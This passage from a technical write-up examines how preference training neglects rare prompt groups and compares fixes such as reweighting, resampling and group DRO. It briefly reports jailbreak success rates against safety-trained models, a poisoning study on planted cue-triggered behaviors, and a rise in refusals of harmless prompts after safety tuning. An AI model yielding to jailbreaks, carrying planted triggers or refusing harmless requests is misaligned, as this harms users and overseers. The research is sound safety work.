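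Sometimes training longer won't fix the neglect. In *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), DPO raised the margins on pairs that expressed majority preferences, while the margins on minority preferences stayed negative and kept falling. Suppose that 80% of labels for a comparison favor one response and 20% favor the other, and that nothing in the prompt tells the model whose preference applies. The loss is lowest when the majority's margin is $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39, and the minority's is −1.39. People disagree here about what counts as a good answer, so the result is little evidence about rare prompts on which everyone would agree.

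### Uneven safety across kinds of harm

The theory allows neglect but doesn't require it, so finding out whether it happens takes evidence from real models. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes using safety-focused reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, into Qwen3-4B-SafeRL. This training raised the model's average safety score from about 60 to over 97.

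*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two models differently, by measuring how much computation an attacker would need before stock jailbreak wordings succeeded on half of a set of harmful requests. Safety training raised this amount by only about 16% overall. For the safety-trained model, the amount also varied about fivefold between categories of harm, and was highest for harassment and lowest for cybercrime. Safety training had improved resistance a lot in some categories and little or not at all in others. In cybercrime, an attacker could get more harmful answers with the same amount of computation after safety training than before it.

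Because the original model serves as a baseline, this is decent evidence that the safety training itself worked unevenly. The reason is much less certain. Ehghaghi and colleagues think skewed training data is the likely cause. They cite *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which counted prompts in ten existing safety test sets and found that some categories had over three times the coverage of others. But those counts don't cover training data. *SORRY-Bench* also lists system intrusion among the overrepresented topics, so if training data had the same skew, cybercrime should have been one of the better-protected categories.

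Counting the model's own training prompts by category would be a much better test, though difficulty could still explain some of the gap. A request for a script that scans a network is harder to judge than a request for messages to bully a classmate, because the script could help a defender or an attacker.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested Tulu 3, an open model with a public copy from each stage of its training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, stock jailbreaks succeeded within ten attempts on 50% of requests. That figure rose to 67% after DPO and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. We would expect such an increase if the later stages neglected dangerous prompts. Confirming this explanation would require repeating those stages with more such prompts and checking whether the increase disappeared.

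### Uneven safety across languages

Languages offer a better comparison, because most safety data is in English and the same harmful request can appear in any language. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, started from 200 harmful requests in English. They replaced the phrases that made each request harmful with blanks, translated the rest, and filled the blanks in the new language. The resulting test covers 60 languages. It shows the following shares of harmful requests that models answered unsafely:

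| Model | Original English | Translated |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% |

An English-only test would have given Olmo a perfect score. But a small share of safety data does not appear to be enough on its own to make a model unsafe, since Llama, one of the six models tested, failed more than twice as often in English as in translation. The comparison is imperfect because the translated requests also contain substituted phrases. A model may also seem safe in a language only because it understands the language too poorly to give a useful answer to a harmful request.

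Neuwinger and colleagues then trained several models on multilingual refusals and harmless answers. For the instruction-tuned Olmo-3-7B, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 21.5% to 4.3% after supervised fine-tuning, and to 2.9% after DPO. However, refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. The models improved almost as much in languages absent from the training data as in those included.

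That last result is hard to explain if each group gets attention according to its share, because a language with a share of zero still benefited. Shared parameters can spread an improvement as well as interfere with it. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) suggests how this might happen. The three models it covers have a general internal signal for harm and signals for particular categories of harm, and the category signals can strengthen the general one. Training on one kind of harmful request might therefore help with others.

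### Does a larger model solve the problem?

A larger model is closer to the theory's unrestricted model, so it might sacrifice rare groups less. Pham, Chan and colleagues tested this in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), using image and text classifiers trained on the average loss. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds were pictured against water, so a classifier could do well on average by relying on the background but fail on the rare pictures of waterbirds on land.

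Pham and colleagues found that larger models did not make such failures worse, although earlier work had suggested they could. Among models first trained on a different, larger dataset, going from an 18-layer network to a 152-layer one cut the worst group's error on the bird task by about 18%. Larger models also did better on a language task, but size made little difference on two tasks with photographs of faces. Without that earlier training, size neither helped nor hurt.

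All of these classifiers labeled nearly all of their training examples correctly, so much of the remaining problem was that they generalized poorly from a few rare examples, not that they failed to fit them. The result is also too old, and its setting too different from preference training, to settle anything about current chat models. In the multilingual test, for example, Apertus-70B did worse than Apertus-8B on translated requests.

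### Experiments that change the share

The most direct test is to change a group's share of the training data and keep everything else the same. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) came close in *Safety Mid-Training*. They added a training stage between a model's initial training on general text and its training as an assistant, and varied the share of unsafe prompts in that stage while keeping the total amount of data fixed. With no unsafe prompts, attacks on Qwen3-4B still succeeded often. With only unsafe prompts, no attacks succeeded, but the model refused far more harmless requests and became worse at general tasks. A share of 25% gave the best balance.

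So the share did matter, but the experiment treated all safety data as one group, and a group with a 25% share is hardly rare. The model also learned by predicting text rather than from preference pairs.

Zhao and colleagues ran a second comparison with fine-tuning sets of about 10,000 examples. Half of the examples in one set concerned safety, while another set had none. For Qwen3-1.7B, trained on answers written by a Claude model, leaving out the safety examples raised the attack success rate from 17.2% to 37.3%. For Qwen3-8B, trained on answers it had written itself, the rate barely changed, going from 12.6% to 11.6%.

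Another experiment used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each response against other responses to the same prompt, which is closer to preference training. Qwen3-4B's final safety score was 13.2 points lower after training on 5,000 general prompts than after training on 5,000 mixed ones. For a copy that had already been through the extra safety stage, the difference was only 1.4 points. The general prompts had no safety reward, so the experiment changed the goal of training as well as the mix of prompts. Even so, it suggests that earlier training can largely preserve a model's safety when later data no longer includes dangerous prompts.

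It may be better to vary the number of rare examples than their percentage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of examples, rather than their share, mainly determined whether a model learned a rare behavior tied to a specific cue. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that when the size of the dataset was fixed, models learned such behaviors best at intermediate shares, because ordinary examples provided a contrast. Both teams planted the behavior and marked it with an obvious cue, which a message from someone in distress may not have. Still, developers should record counts as well as shares, because a group that makes up 0.05% of the data has five pairs in a set of 10,000 but 5,000 in a set of ten million.

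### Telling rarity from difficulty and bad labels

Simulations by Ramesh and colleagues show why the cause matters. They generated 300 preference pairs from two groups and trained a simple mathematical model on them. In one version, the groups differed only in size. In another, they were the same size, but one group's responses were harder to tell apart. Weighting each pair in inverse proportion to its group's size worked fairly well in the first version. It changed nothing in the second because all the weights were the same.

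Their experiment with a real language model, Gemma-2B, shows another way to misread an uneven result. They trained it on survey answers from five countries, and it did worst on two of them. But it was already weakest on those two before preference training began, so preference training could not have caused the gap originally. If the group numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, the two were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data of the five.

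A developer should therefore test each group before preference training as well as after it. If a group was already weak, preference training has at most failed to repair the problem. If it became weak during training, some further checks can narrow down the cause:

| Check | If the group is mainly rare | If it is mainly difficult | If its labels are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut a common group to the same number of examples and retrain | The common group now fails about as often | The common group still does well | The common group still does well |
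| Replace some common examples with new, carefully labeled ones from the weak group | Failures fall | Failures fall slowly or not at all | Failures fall, mostly because the labels are better |
| Have experts relabel a sample of the group's pairs | They mostly agree with the old labels | They mostly agree, perhaps after more thought | They often disagree with the old labels |

Suppose billing questions make up 20% of the training data and the model fails on 2% of them, while overdose questions make up 0.5% and the model fails on 15% of them. The developer cuts billing questions to 0.5%, replaces the removed ones with other common prompts, and trains again for the same number of steps. If the model now fails on 14% of billing questions, rarity is enough to explain most of the gap. If it fails on 3%, overdose questions are probably harder or have worse labels. The developer needs to train each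 version several times with different random seeds, because failure rates can differ by a few points even between two runs on identical data.

Relabeling takes fewer resources than retraining, so it makes sense to do it first. It can also expose faults in the test. When Neuwinger and colleagues asked people to check their prompts, the raters agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some of the refusals counted as errors may have been reasonable.

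If the group turns out to be too rare, one more comparison helps the developer choose a remedy. The developer can train one copy of the model with the group's existing examples repeated ten times, and another with ten times as many different examples. If both copies improve equally on unseen prompts, the group mainly lacked weight. If only the copy with new examples improves, the group lacked variety, and extra weight will mostly teach the model to memorize the few existing examples.

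## Giving rare groups a fixed extra weight

When a model does poorly on a group because the group is rare, the simplest remedy is to give the group more weight in training. A developer can multiply the loss on the group's examples by a constant (reweighting) or draw those examples more often for each training batch (resampling). Both methods need only a group label on each training example. They are equivalent in theory but behave differently in practice, and both can stop helping if training goes on long enough.

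### Reweighting and resampling

The usual constant is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data. With $K$ groups, it makes every group count equally:

$$w_g = \frac{1}{K p_g} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_g p_g w_g L_g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_g L_g$$

Suppose that 50 of 10,000 preference pairs concern overdoses and the other 9,950 form a second group. Each overdose pair gets a weight of 100, and each of the others gets about 0.5.

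A developer who finds this too drastic can use a milder version. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a common scheme that samples each group in proportion to $n_g^{1/\tau}$, where $n_g$ is the group's number of examples and $\tau$ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the shares unchanged, and a very high one makes them nearly equal. The multilingual model mT5 used a temperature of about 3.33, which cut the ratio of English to Swahili from 2,733:1 to about 11:1. In the overdose example, a temperature of 2 would raise the rare group's share from 0.5% to 6.6%.

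Reweighting draws an example from group $g$ with probability $p_g$ and multiplies its gradient by $w_g$. Resampling draws it with probability $p_g w_g$ and leaves the gradient unchanged. Both methods give the same average update, but the variance differs. An, Ying and Zhu (2020) worked out the difference in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*. The share that the developer wants the group to have is $a_g = p_g w_g$. In the variance, the group's squared gradient is multiplied by $a_g$ under resampling and by $a_g^2/p_g$ under reweighting. For the overdose pairs, this factor is 0.5 under resampling and 50 under reweighting.

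With a batch size of 32, about 85% of batches would contain no overdose pair. When one did appear, it would carry about six times the combined weight of the other 31 pairs. If the training run clips large gradients, it would shrink these updates, so the group would have less influence than its weight implies.

Such jumps can push a model out of a good solution. An and colleagues built a loss with two valleys, the deeper one belonging to a group that made up 60% of the population but only 10% of the data. They started training near the bottom of the deeper valley with a learning rate of 0.5. With reweighting, the model moved to the shallower valley within a few steps, while with resampling it stayed in the deeper one. By their formulas, the deeper valley is stable at learning rates up to 2 with resampling, but only up to 1/3 with reweighting.

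Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in machine translation. They trained a model to translate English into Czech, using 56 million examples, and into Romanian, using 600,000. The variance in gradient size between batches was 2.25 with reweighting and 0.62 with resampling, and the model learned Romanian faster with resampling. Given enough training, both methods reached the same validation loss.

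Resampling can repeat the rare pairs so often that the model memorizes them. If 10,000 draws are split equally between the overdose pairs and the rest, the model makes about 100 passes over the overdose pairs and half a pass over the rest. When Li and colleagues paired Romanian with French and used sampling temperatures of 3 and 5, the model overfitted Romanian before it had finished learning French.

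### Why the weight can stop mattering

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favor of one class to 256 to 1 in favor of the other. The weights strongly affected how many images the classifiers labeled as dogs early in training, but had no clear effect after 1,000 passes over the data. The effect also faded when the researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading on cats and dogs.

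A weight settles a conflict between examples, and a model large enough to fit every training example has no conflict to settle. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, turned this intuition into a proof. (ERM is average training.) Take a linear model that predicts $\theta \cdot x$, has more parameters than training examples, and learns by gradient descent on squared error. With weight $q_i$ on example $i$ and learning rate $\eta$, each step is

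$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_i q_i\,(\theta_t \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

Each training step adds some multiple of each input $x_i$ to the parameters, and the example weights change only the multiples. The parameters therefore always equal their starting values plus a linear combination of the inputs. If no input is a linear combination of the others, exactly one such setting of the parameters fits all the examples, so training reaches it under any weights that bring the training error to zero.

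The proof also covers weights that change during training, as long as they settle at positive values. Zhai and colleagues checked it on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Training on the average loss, inverse-frequency weights and an adaptive method all reached the same parameters. Zhai and colleagues also extended the result to very wide neural networks, where the gap between weighted and unweighted predictions shrinks toward zero as the width grows.

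DPO uses a logistic loss, which behaves a little differently because it can always fall further if the margins grow, so the parameters never settle. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that if a linear model can rank every example correctly, its parameters head in the max-margin direction, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given parameter size. Zhai and colleagues show that weighting the examples doesn't change this direction.

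A model with two adjustable numbers illustrates this. Its margin is $a$ on every common training pair and $b$ on every rare one. Both start at zero, and 99% of the training pairs are common. On a new rare pair, the model's margin is $3b - 2a$, so what it learns from common pairs lowers this margin. Training time is the number of steps times the learning rate.

| Training time | $a$, average training | $b$, average training | New pair's margin, average training | New pair's margin, equal group weights |
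|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.05 | −4.2 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.2 | −7.3 | 6.2 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 6.9 | −2.3 | 10.8 |
| 10,000,000 | 16.1 | 11.5 | 2.3 | 15.4 |

With equal weights, $a$ and $b$ are equal throughout, which is already the max-margin direction. Average training moves toward that direction, with $b$ rising from 2% of $a$ to 71%, but it ranks the new pair wrongly until the training time passes about a million. The theorem is correct here but almost irrelevant to anyone who stops earlier. How quickly the weights' effect fades in a real model has to be measured. In Byrd and Lipton's networks, it faded within 1,000 passes.

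Regularization, a penalty that keeps the parameters small or close to their starting values, can preserve the effect of the weights if it is strong enough. Zhai and colleagues prove for wide networks that if the training error still falls below some small $\epsilon$, the predictions differ from those of average training by at most on the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. To make a real difference, the penalty must therefore make the model fit its training data noticeably worse. Byrd and Lipton found that penalizing large parameters restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

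### When the model memorizes the rare group

If every weighting leads to the same solution, that solution needs to be good. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found cases where it was bad. They trained image classifiers of increasing size with inverse-frequency weights on two tasks. One was the waterbird task that Pham and colleagues also used. The other was telling blond hair from other hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men were the rare group.

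| Task | Worst-group test error, best small model | Worst-group test error, models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The best small models still misclassified some training examples, including 12.4% of those in the worst group on CelebA. The large models misclassified none, yet they did far worse on new pictures from the rare groups.

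Sagawa and colleagues' explanation is that training favors solutions that memorize as few examples as possible. A classifier that relies on the background has to memorize only the few waterbirds on land. One that relies on the bird itself may have to memorize every picture, common or rare, in which the bird is hard to see. When the rare group is small enough, relying on the background requires less memorization. Removing common examples changes how many examples the model must memorize, but giving rare ones extra weight doesn't. On CelebA, a large model trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, and its average error was about the same as the small model's.

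These are older results on image classifiers, and later work has qualified the finding about model size. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that larger pretrained models generally did better on the worst group, provided that the training classes were suitably balanced. But when they fine-tuned BERT to detect toxic comments, reweighting and resampling the rarer class both helped only at first. Over a long run, worst-group accuracy collapsed and ended no better than without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting to the rarest examples, and well-timed early stopping appeared to reduce the drop.

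Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error*, analyze a weight whose effect does not fade. It multiplies the target rather than the loss, so the model has to fit rare examples by a wider margin. In their linear setting, this lowers the rare group's error and raises the common group's. In a simulation with 10 rare examples out of 200, worst-group error fell as the rare group's target grew, until the common group had the higher error.

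A developer could try something similar in preference training, but the fixed reward gap that Meta once added to its reward-model loss would not work. Once margins are large, requiring an extra gap of $\delta$ is almost equivalent to multiplying the loss by $e^{\delta}$, so its effect should fade like that of any other weight. Zhai and colleagues also note that scaling the outputs changes the final solution, while adding a constant to them changes only the path to it.

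The most recent evidence comes from Delzer and Bender (2026), whose *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* mostly used datasets with only eight training images in each rare group. On one synthetic task, average training reached 100% accuracy on every group's training images but 1.8% on new images from the worst group. They did not test plain fixed weights, but they tested a close relative that retrains only the model's last layer on equal numbers from each group. It raised worst-group accuracy to just 4.8%. On a medical dataset whose smallest group had 93 training images, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%. Delzer and Bender think the larger group was probably the reason, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

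### How far this reaches into preference training

No theorem here covers a full-size language model trained on each preference pair only once. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) comes closest. It replaces the model with a linear approximation around its starting parameters and assumes that some change to those parameters would rank every pair correctly. DPO then converges to the max-margin direction. Together with Zhai and colleagues' result for linear models, this implies that fixed weights would not change that direction for the approximated model. But Zhai and colleagues point out that the approximation breaks down in real networks when a logistic loss drives the parameters toward infinity.

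Two features of preference training should help weights keep their effect, though both are inferences. First, many runs make a single pass over the data, which is when Byrd and Lipton found that weights mattered most. Second, training is meant to keep the model near its reference model, which acts as regularization. RLHF enforces this with an explicit penalty. Whether DPO keeps the model close is less certain, since *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that DPO's penalty fails and that DPO can therefore damage skills unrelated to the preference data.

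Preference data may also break the assumption that the model can fit everything. In *No Preference Left Behind*, the minority margins that stayed negative came from GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, two small language models, so these models were not fitting every pair. Where labels conflict, a weight changes the result however long training runs. In the earlier 80–20 example, a weight of 4 on the minority labels moves the best margin from 1.39 to zero. Choosing that weight means deciding whose preferences count, and it does not help with a rare prompt that has a clear right answer.

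Over many passes through the data, the weights' effect on BERT faded in one study, and BERT's worst-group accuracy collapsed in another. Li and colleagues tested translation and ordinary text prediction. Ramesh and colleagues compared fixed weights with adaptive ones in preference training, but on survey answers. None of these studies covered preference training on dangerous prompts. The classifier results are a good reason not to trust a low training loss on the rare group, but they don't show that weighting is useless for language models.

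### Choosing the weight and checking that it works

Adding distinct examples helps more than increasing the weight, so it makes sense to collect them first. Fifty new overdose pairs, written about different drugs, ages and situations, double the group's influence without repeating any example. They also make memorization less effective as a shortcut.

A cap on the weight limits the noise. Statisticians measure the precision lost to unequal weights with the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. With full inverse-frequency weights, the 10,000 pairs in the overdose example have an effective sample size of only about 200. With a weight of 10 on overdose pairs and 1 on the rest, the effective sample size is about 7,300, and the overdose group still gets 4.8% of the total weight, nearly ten times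 its natural share.

For larger boosts, resampling with a limit on how often each example repeats is usually steadier. LaBonte and colleagues reduced repetition by discarding some of the common class before resampling, which beat either step alone on two of their three unbalanced datasets. Keeping 2,000 of the 9,950 common pairs would cut the repeats needed for balance from 199 to 40 per pass. Discarding data risks removing examples of another rare group, as happened on the waterbird task when LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes by discarding data alone.

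Li and colleagues instead lowered the boost partway through training, using a temperature of 5 for the first half and 1 for the second. Compared with no boost, this raised scores on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by 3.1 points for translation into the languages with the least data and lowered them by 0.2 points for the languages with the most. Keeping the temperature at 5 throughout gave similar results for the rarer languages, but the languages with the most data scored 1.5 points lower.

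The developer should stop training when failures on held-out prompts from the worst group stop falling, even if the average is still improving. This requires enough held-out prompts from each group. Delzer and Bender had two validation images per rare group in most of their datasets, so a group's accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and they found it unreliable to select models that way. Even with 100 prompts, a measured failure rate of 15% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, so small differences between checkpoints are weak evidence that one is better.

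If the margins on rare training pairs keep rising while answers to held-out prompts from the same group get no better, the model is memorizing the pairs, and the extra weight no longer helps it learn anything useful. Rewording some of the training prompts is a quick further check, because a model that has learned the underlying point should still answer the new versions well.

The other groups need monitoring too, especially small ones that received no boost. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) examined weights meant to even out how often a simple classifier gave different groups a positive prediction. For groups that started with the higher rate, the weights lowered that rate by 0.4 percentage points when the group was the majority, but by 1.5 points, from 12.6% to 11.1%, when it was a minority. Boosting overdose prompts could likewise make the model worse on some other rare kind of prompt,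 and its average performance would barely change.

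## Group DRO: shifting weight to the group that does worst

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, adjusts each group's weight during training, whereas fixed weights require a developer to decide beforehand how much help each group will need. It tracks each group's loss and moves weight toward the groups where the loss is highest. A rare group can therefore lose weight to a more difficult common group once the model handles the rare one well.

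### The objective and the algorithm

Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the loss under the worst data distribution in a chosen set. In group DRO, the set contains every mixture of some predefined groups:

$$\min_\theta\, \max_q\, \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta\, \max_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$, and the weights $q_g$ are never negative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because, for any given model, the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. Each group's share of the data no longer appears in the formula.

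The obvious algorithm would find the worst group at every step and train only on that one. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that an earlier method of this kind could be unstable. Their alternative changes the weights gradually and has become the standard algorithm. Each step has four parts:

1. Measure the groups' losses on a batch of examples.
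2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Divide the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model, multiplying each group's gradient by its weight.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each, their losses are 0.2 and 0.9, and the step size is 1. The first update changes the weights to 0.33 and 0.67. If the losses stay the same, the second changes them to 0.20 and 0.80, and after ten updates the second group has 99.9% of the weight. In real training, the extra weight usually lowers that group's loss, though the other group often does somewhat worse. The weights stop changing when the two losses are equal.

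Only the gaps between losses matter, because adding the same amount to every loss cancels out in the third part. The step size therefore has to suit the gaps. With a step size of 1, a gap of 0.7 doubles the ratio between two weights at each step, while a gap of 70 would put almost all the weight on one group in one step.

The extra bookkeeping added less than 5% to training time. Sagawa and colleagues also proved that for convex losses, where training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, the result approaches the best possible worst-group loss at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Neural network losses are not convex, so for language models the evidence has to come from experiments.

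### Why group DRO needs regularization

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on the waterbird and hair-color tasks from the previous section and on MultiNLI, where BERT had to predict whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Contradictions often contain words like "never," so a model can do well on average by treating such words as a sign of contradiction. The smallest group, with 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, consisted of pairs whose second sentence contained one of these words but followed from the first.

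| Task and training setup | Worst-group test accuracy, average training | Worst-group test accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, long training | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| CelebA, long training | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI, long training | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, strong penalty on large parameters | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
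| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

After long training with the usual settings, group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. The models labeled almost every training example correctly, even in the worst group, so the groups' losses barely differed and group DRO had little basis for shifting weight. The remaining problem was poor generalization, as it was with fixed weights in large models.

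Regularization keeps the model from fitting all the training data, so better accuracy on one group can mean worse accuracy on another. Average training favors the common groups, which is why its worst-group accuracy on the image tasks fell under regularization. Group DRO favors the worst group, and because regularization also shrinks the gap between training and test accuracy, that group's test accuracy rises. For BERT, regularizing by penalizing large parameters did not help, but stopping after three passes over the data did.

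Preference training commonly makes a single pass over the data, which is closer to the early-stopping rows than to the long-training ones. Group DRO may therefore have some effect there, but we can't estimate how much from classifier results.

Even with regularization, small groups generalize worse than large ones. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points between training and test for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. With $C = 2$, this would add 0.28 to the loss of a group of 50 overdose pairs and 0.02 to that of a group of 9,950 other pairs, so training would still shift weight to the overdose pairs after the measured losses had become equal. The adjustment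 raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Setting $C$ too high made the model perform worse on the larger groups.

### Comparison with fixed weights

Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with the resampling method from the previous section, which draws equally often from every group. They tuned the regularization for each method and chose the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

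| Worst-group test accuracy | Average training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image tasks, equal sampling achieved most of the improvement. On MultiNLI it did worse than training on the average loss, apparently because it gave the rarest group too much weight. A small group doesn't necessarily have the highest loss, and group DRO can reduce its weight when other groups do worse.

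For convex losses, there are always fixed group weights that work as well as group DRO, but finding them amounts to solving the group DRO problem. For other losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points and one adjustable parameter. A compromise value gives a worst-case loss of 0.6, but minimizing any weighted average of the two losses leads to a value that fits one point well and leaves the other with a loss of 1.0.

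### GR-DPO and GR-IPO

Ramesh and colleagues brought group DRO to preference training in 2024. Their objective replaces the average DPO loss with the highest DPO loss of any group:

$$\min_\pi\, \max_g\, L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

where $D_g$ contains the preference pairs of group $g$. This is GR-DPO. The paper's own name for the method is GRPO, the same abbreviation as group relative policy optimization, which is unrelated.

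GR-IPO does the same with the loss of identity preference optimization (IPO):

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big], \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

DPO rewards an ever larger gap between the chosen and rejected responses. IPO instead targets a gap of $1/(2\beta)$, which is meant to limit overfitting. This fixed target also prevents the losses from all shrinking to zero unless the model can match it on every pair.

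The algorithm draws pairs at their natural frequency and divides both the loss and the gradient by the group's share of the data. Each pair from a group that makes up 0.5% of the data therefore counts 200 times. As with fixed weights, the drawback is that the rare group affects training in occasional large jumps.

In the two-group simulations described earlier, GR-DPO and GR-IPO had lower worst-group losses than ordinary DPO and IPO. Their advantage over fixed weights was clearest when one group was harder to learn. Ramesh and colleagues also measured reward error, the true reward lost by choosing the response the trained model ranks highest. In one of their designs, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than IPO but a higher worst-group reward error, which they attributed to overfitting.

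The Gemma-2B experiment used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. Each prompt named the country and asked for its people's opinion. The country's most popular answer was the chosen response, and a random alternative was the rejected one. Averaged over five runs, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than IPO, ranked more of the worst group's pairs correctly, and narrowed the gap between the countries. It did so by moving weight toward the two countries that had started out weakest. Ramesh and colleagues show these gains only in charts, without stating their size.

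The comparison has some weaknesses. With a tenth of the data reserved for testing, Egypt had about 57 test questions and Japan about 71, so one answer moves a country's accuracy by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. GR-IPO also used twice the learning rate of IPO, and its schedule lowered that rate when the worst group's validation loss stopped improving, while IPO's schedule tracked the average loss. Some of the benefit may have come from the schedule rather than the group weights.

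The experiment also shows how much the step size for the group weights depends on the loss. With $\beta = 0.01$, IPO's target gap is 50, so every pair starts with a loss of 2,500. The researchers used a step size of 0.0000005.

These groups are populations with different opinions. Each prompt names the country whose opinion the model should give, and a failure means picking an answer that is less popular there, which puts nobody in danger. When someone writes that they have taken an overdose, the message has no group label, almost everyone would agree on what a good answer looks like, and a wrong answer could be fatal. The study is evidence that group DRO can even out preference losses between populations, but it did not test whether the method makes a model safer on rare, dangerous prompts.

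### Two methods from 2026

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, argue that shifting weight between groups covers only one way deployment can differ from training. Their method covers three. It finds the worst mix of groups within a set distance of the training mix, shifts the numerical representation of each prompt in the direction that raises the loss most, and assumes that some share of the preference labels could be wrong. This assumption keeps the model from becoming overconfident. If up to 5% of labels could be wrong, the ideal margin between the two responses is $\log(0.95/0.05)$, about 2.9, instead of infinite.

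They tested it on a dataset of emotional texts, with preferences simulated by reward models and six groups found by automatic clustering. The table shows worst-group preference accuracy, the share of pairs ranked correctly in the worst group, for Qwen2.5-0.5B:

| Test data | DPO | Group weights only | Prompt shifts only | Full TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 77.8% | 77.3% | 83.8% | 85.1% |
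| Different mix of groups | 76.2% | 76.8% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Synonyms in prompts | 77.0% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 82.6% |
| Different preferences | 78.2% | 79.2% | 83.0% | 82.3% |
| All three changes | 76.4% | 76.1% | 79.7% | 79.9% |

The version with only group weights is essentially GR-DPO, and it barely improved on DPO, even when the change was in the mix of groups. On Llama-3.2-1B, its worst-group accuracy was between 0.2 points lower and 0.8 points higher than DPO's. Most of the improvement on Qwen came from shifting the prompts. Regularization may again be the reason, since training on shifted prompts makes the data harder to memorize. Group weights may also have helped little because clusters of similar texts don't correspond to the model's weaknesses.

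Group DRO can lower accuracy. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) trained models to label messages between patients and clinicians, using nine categories such as shared decision-making. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, standard group DRO lowered the three smaller Llama models' F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false labels, by an average of 1.9 points for the main categories.

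They blame several features of the standard algorithm. It updates the weights using losses from single batches, which may contain few examples of a group or none. It gives some weight to every group, even the easy ones. And because the weights add up to 1, raising one group's weight always takes weight from the others.

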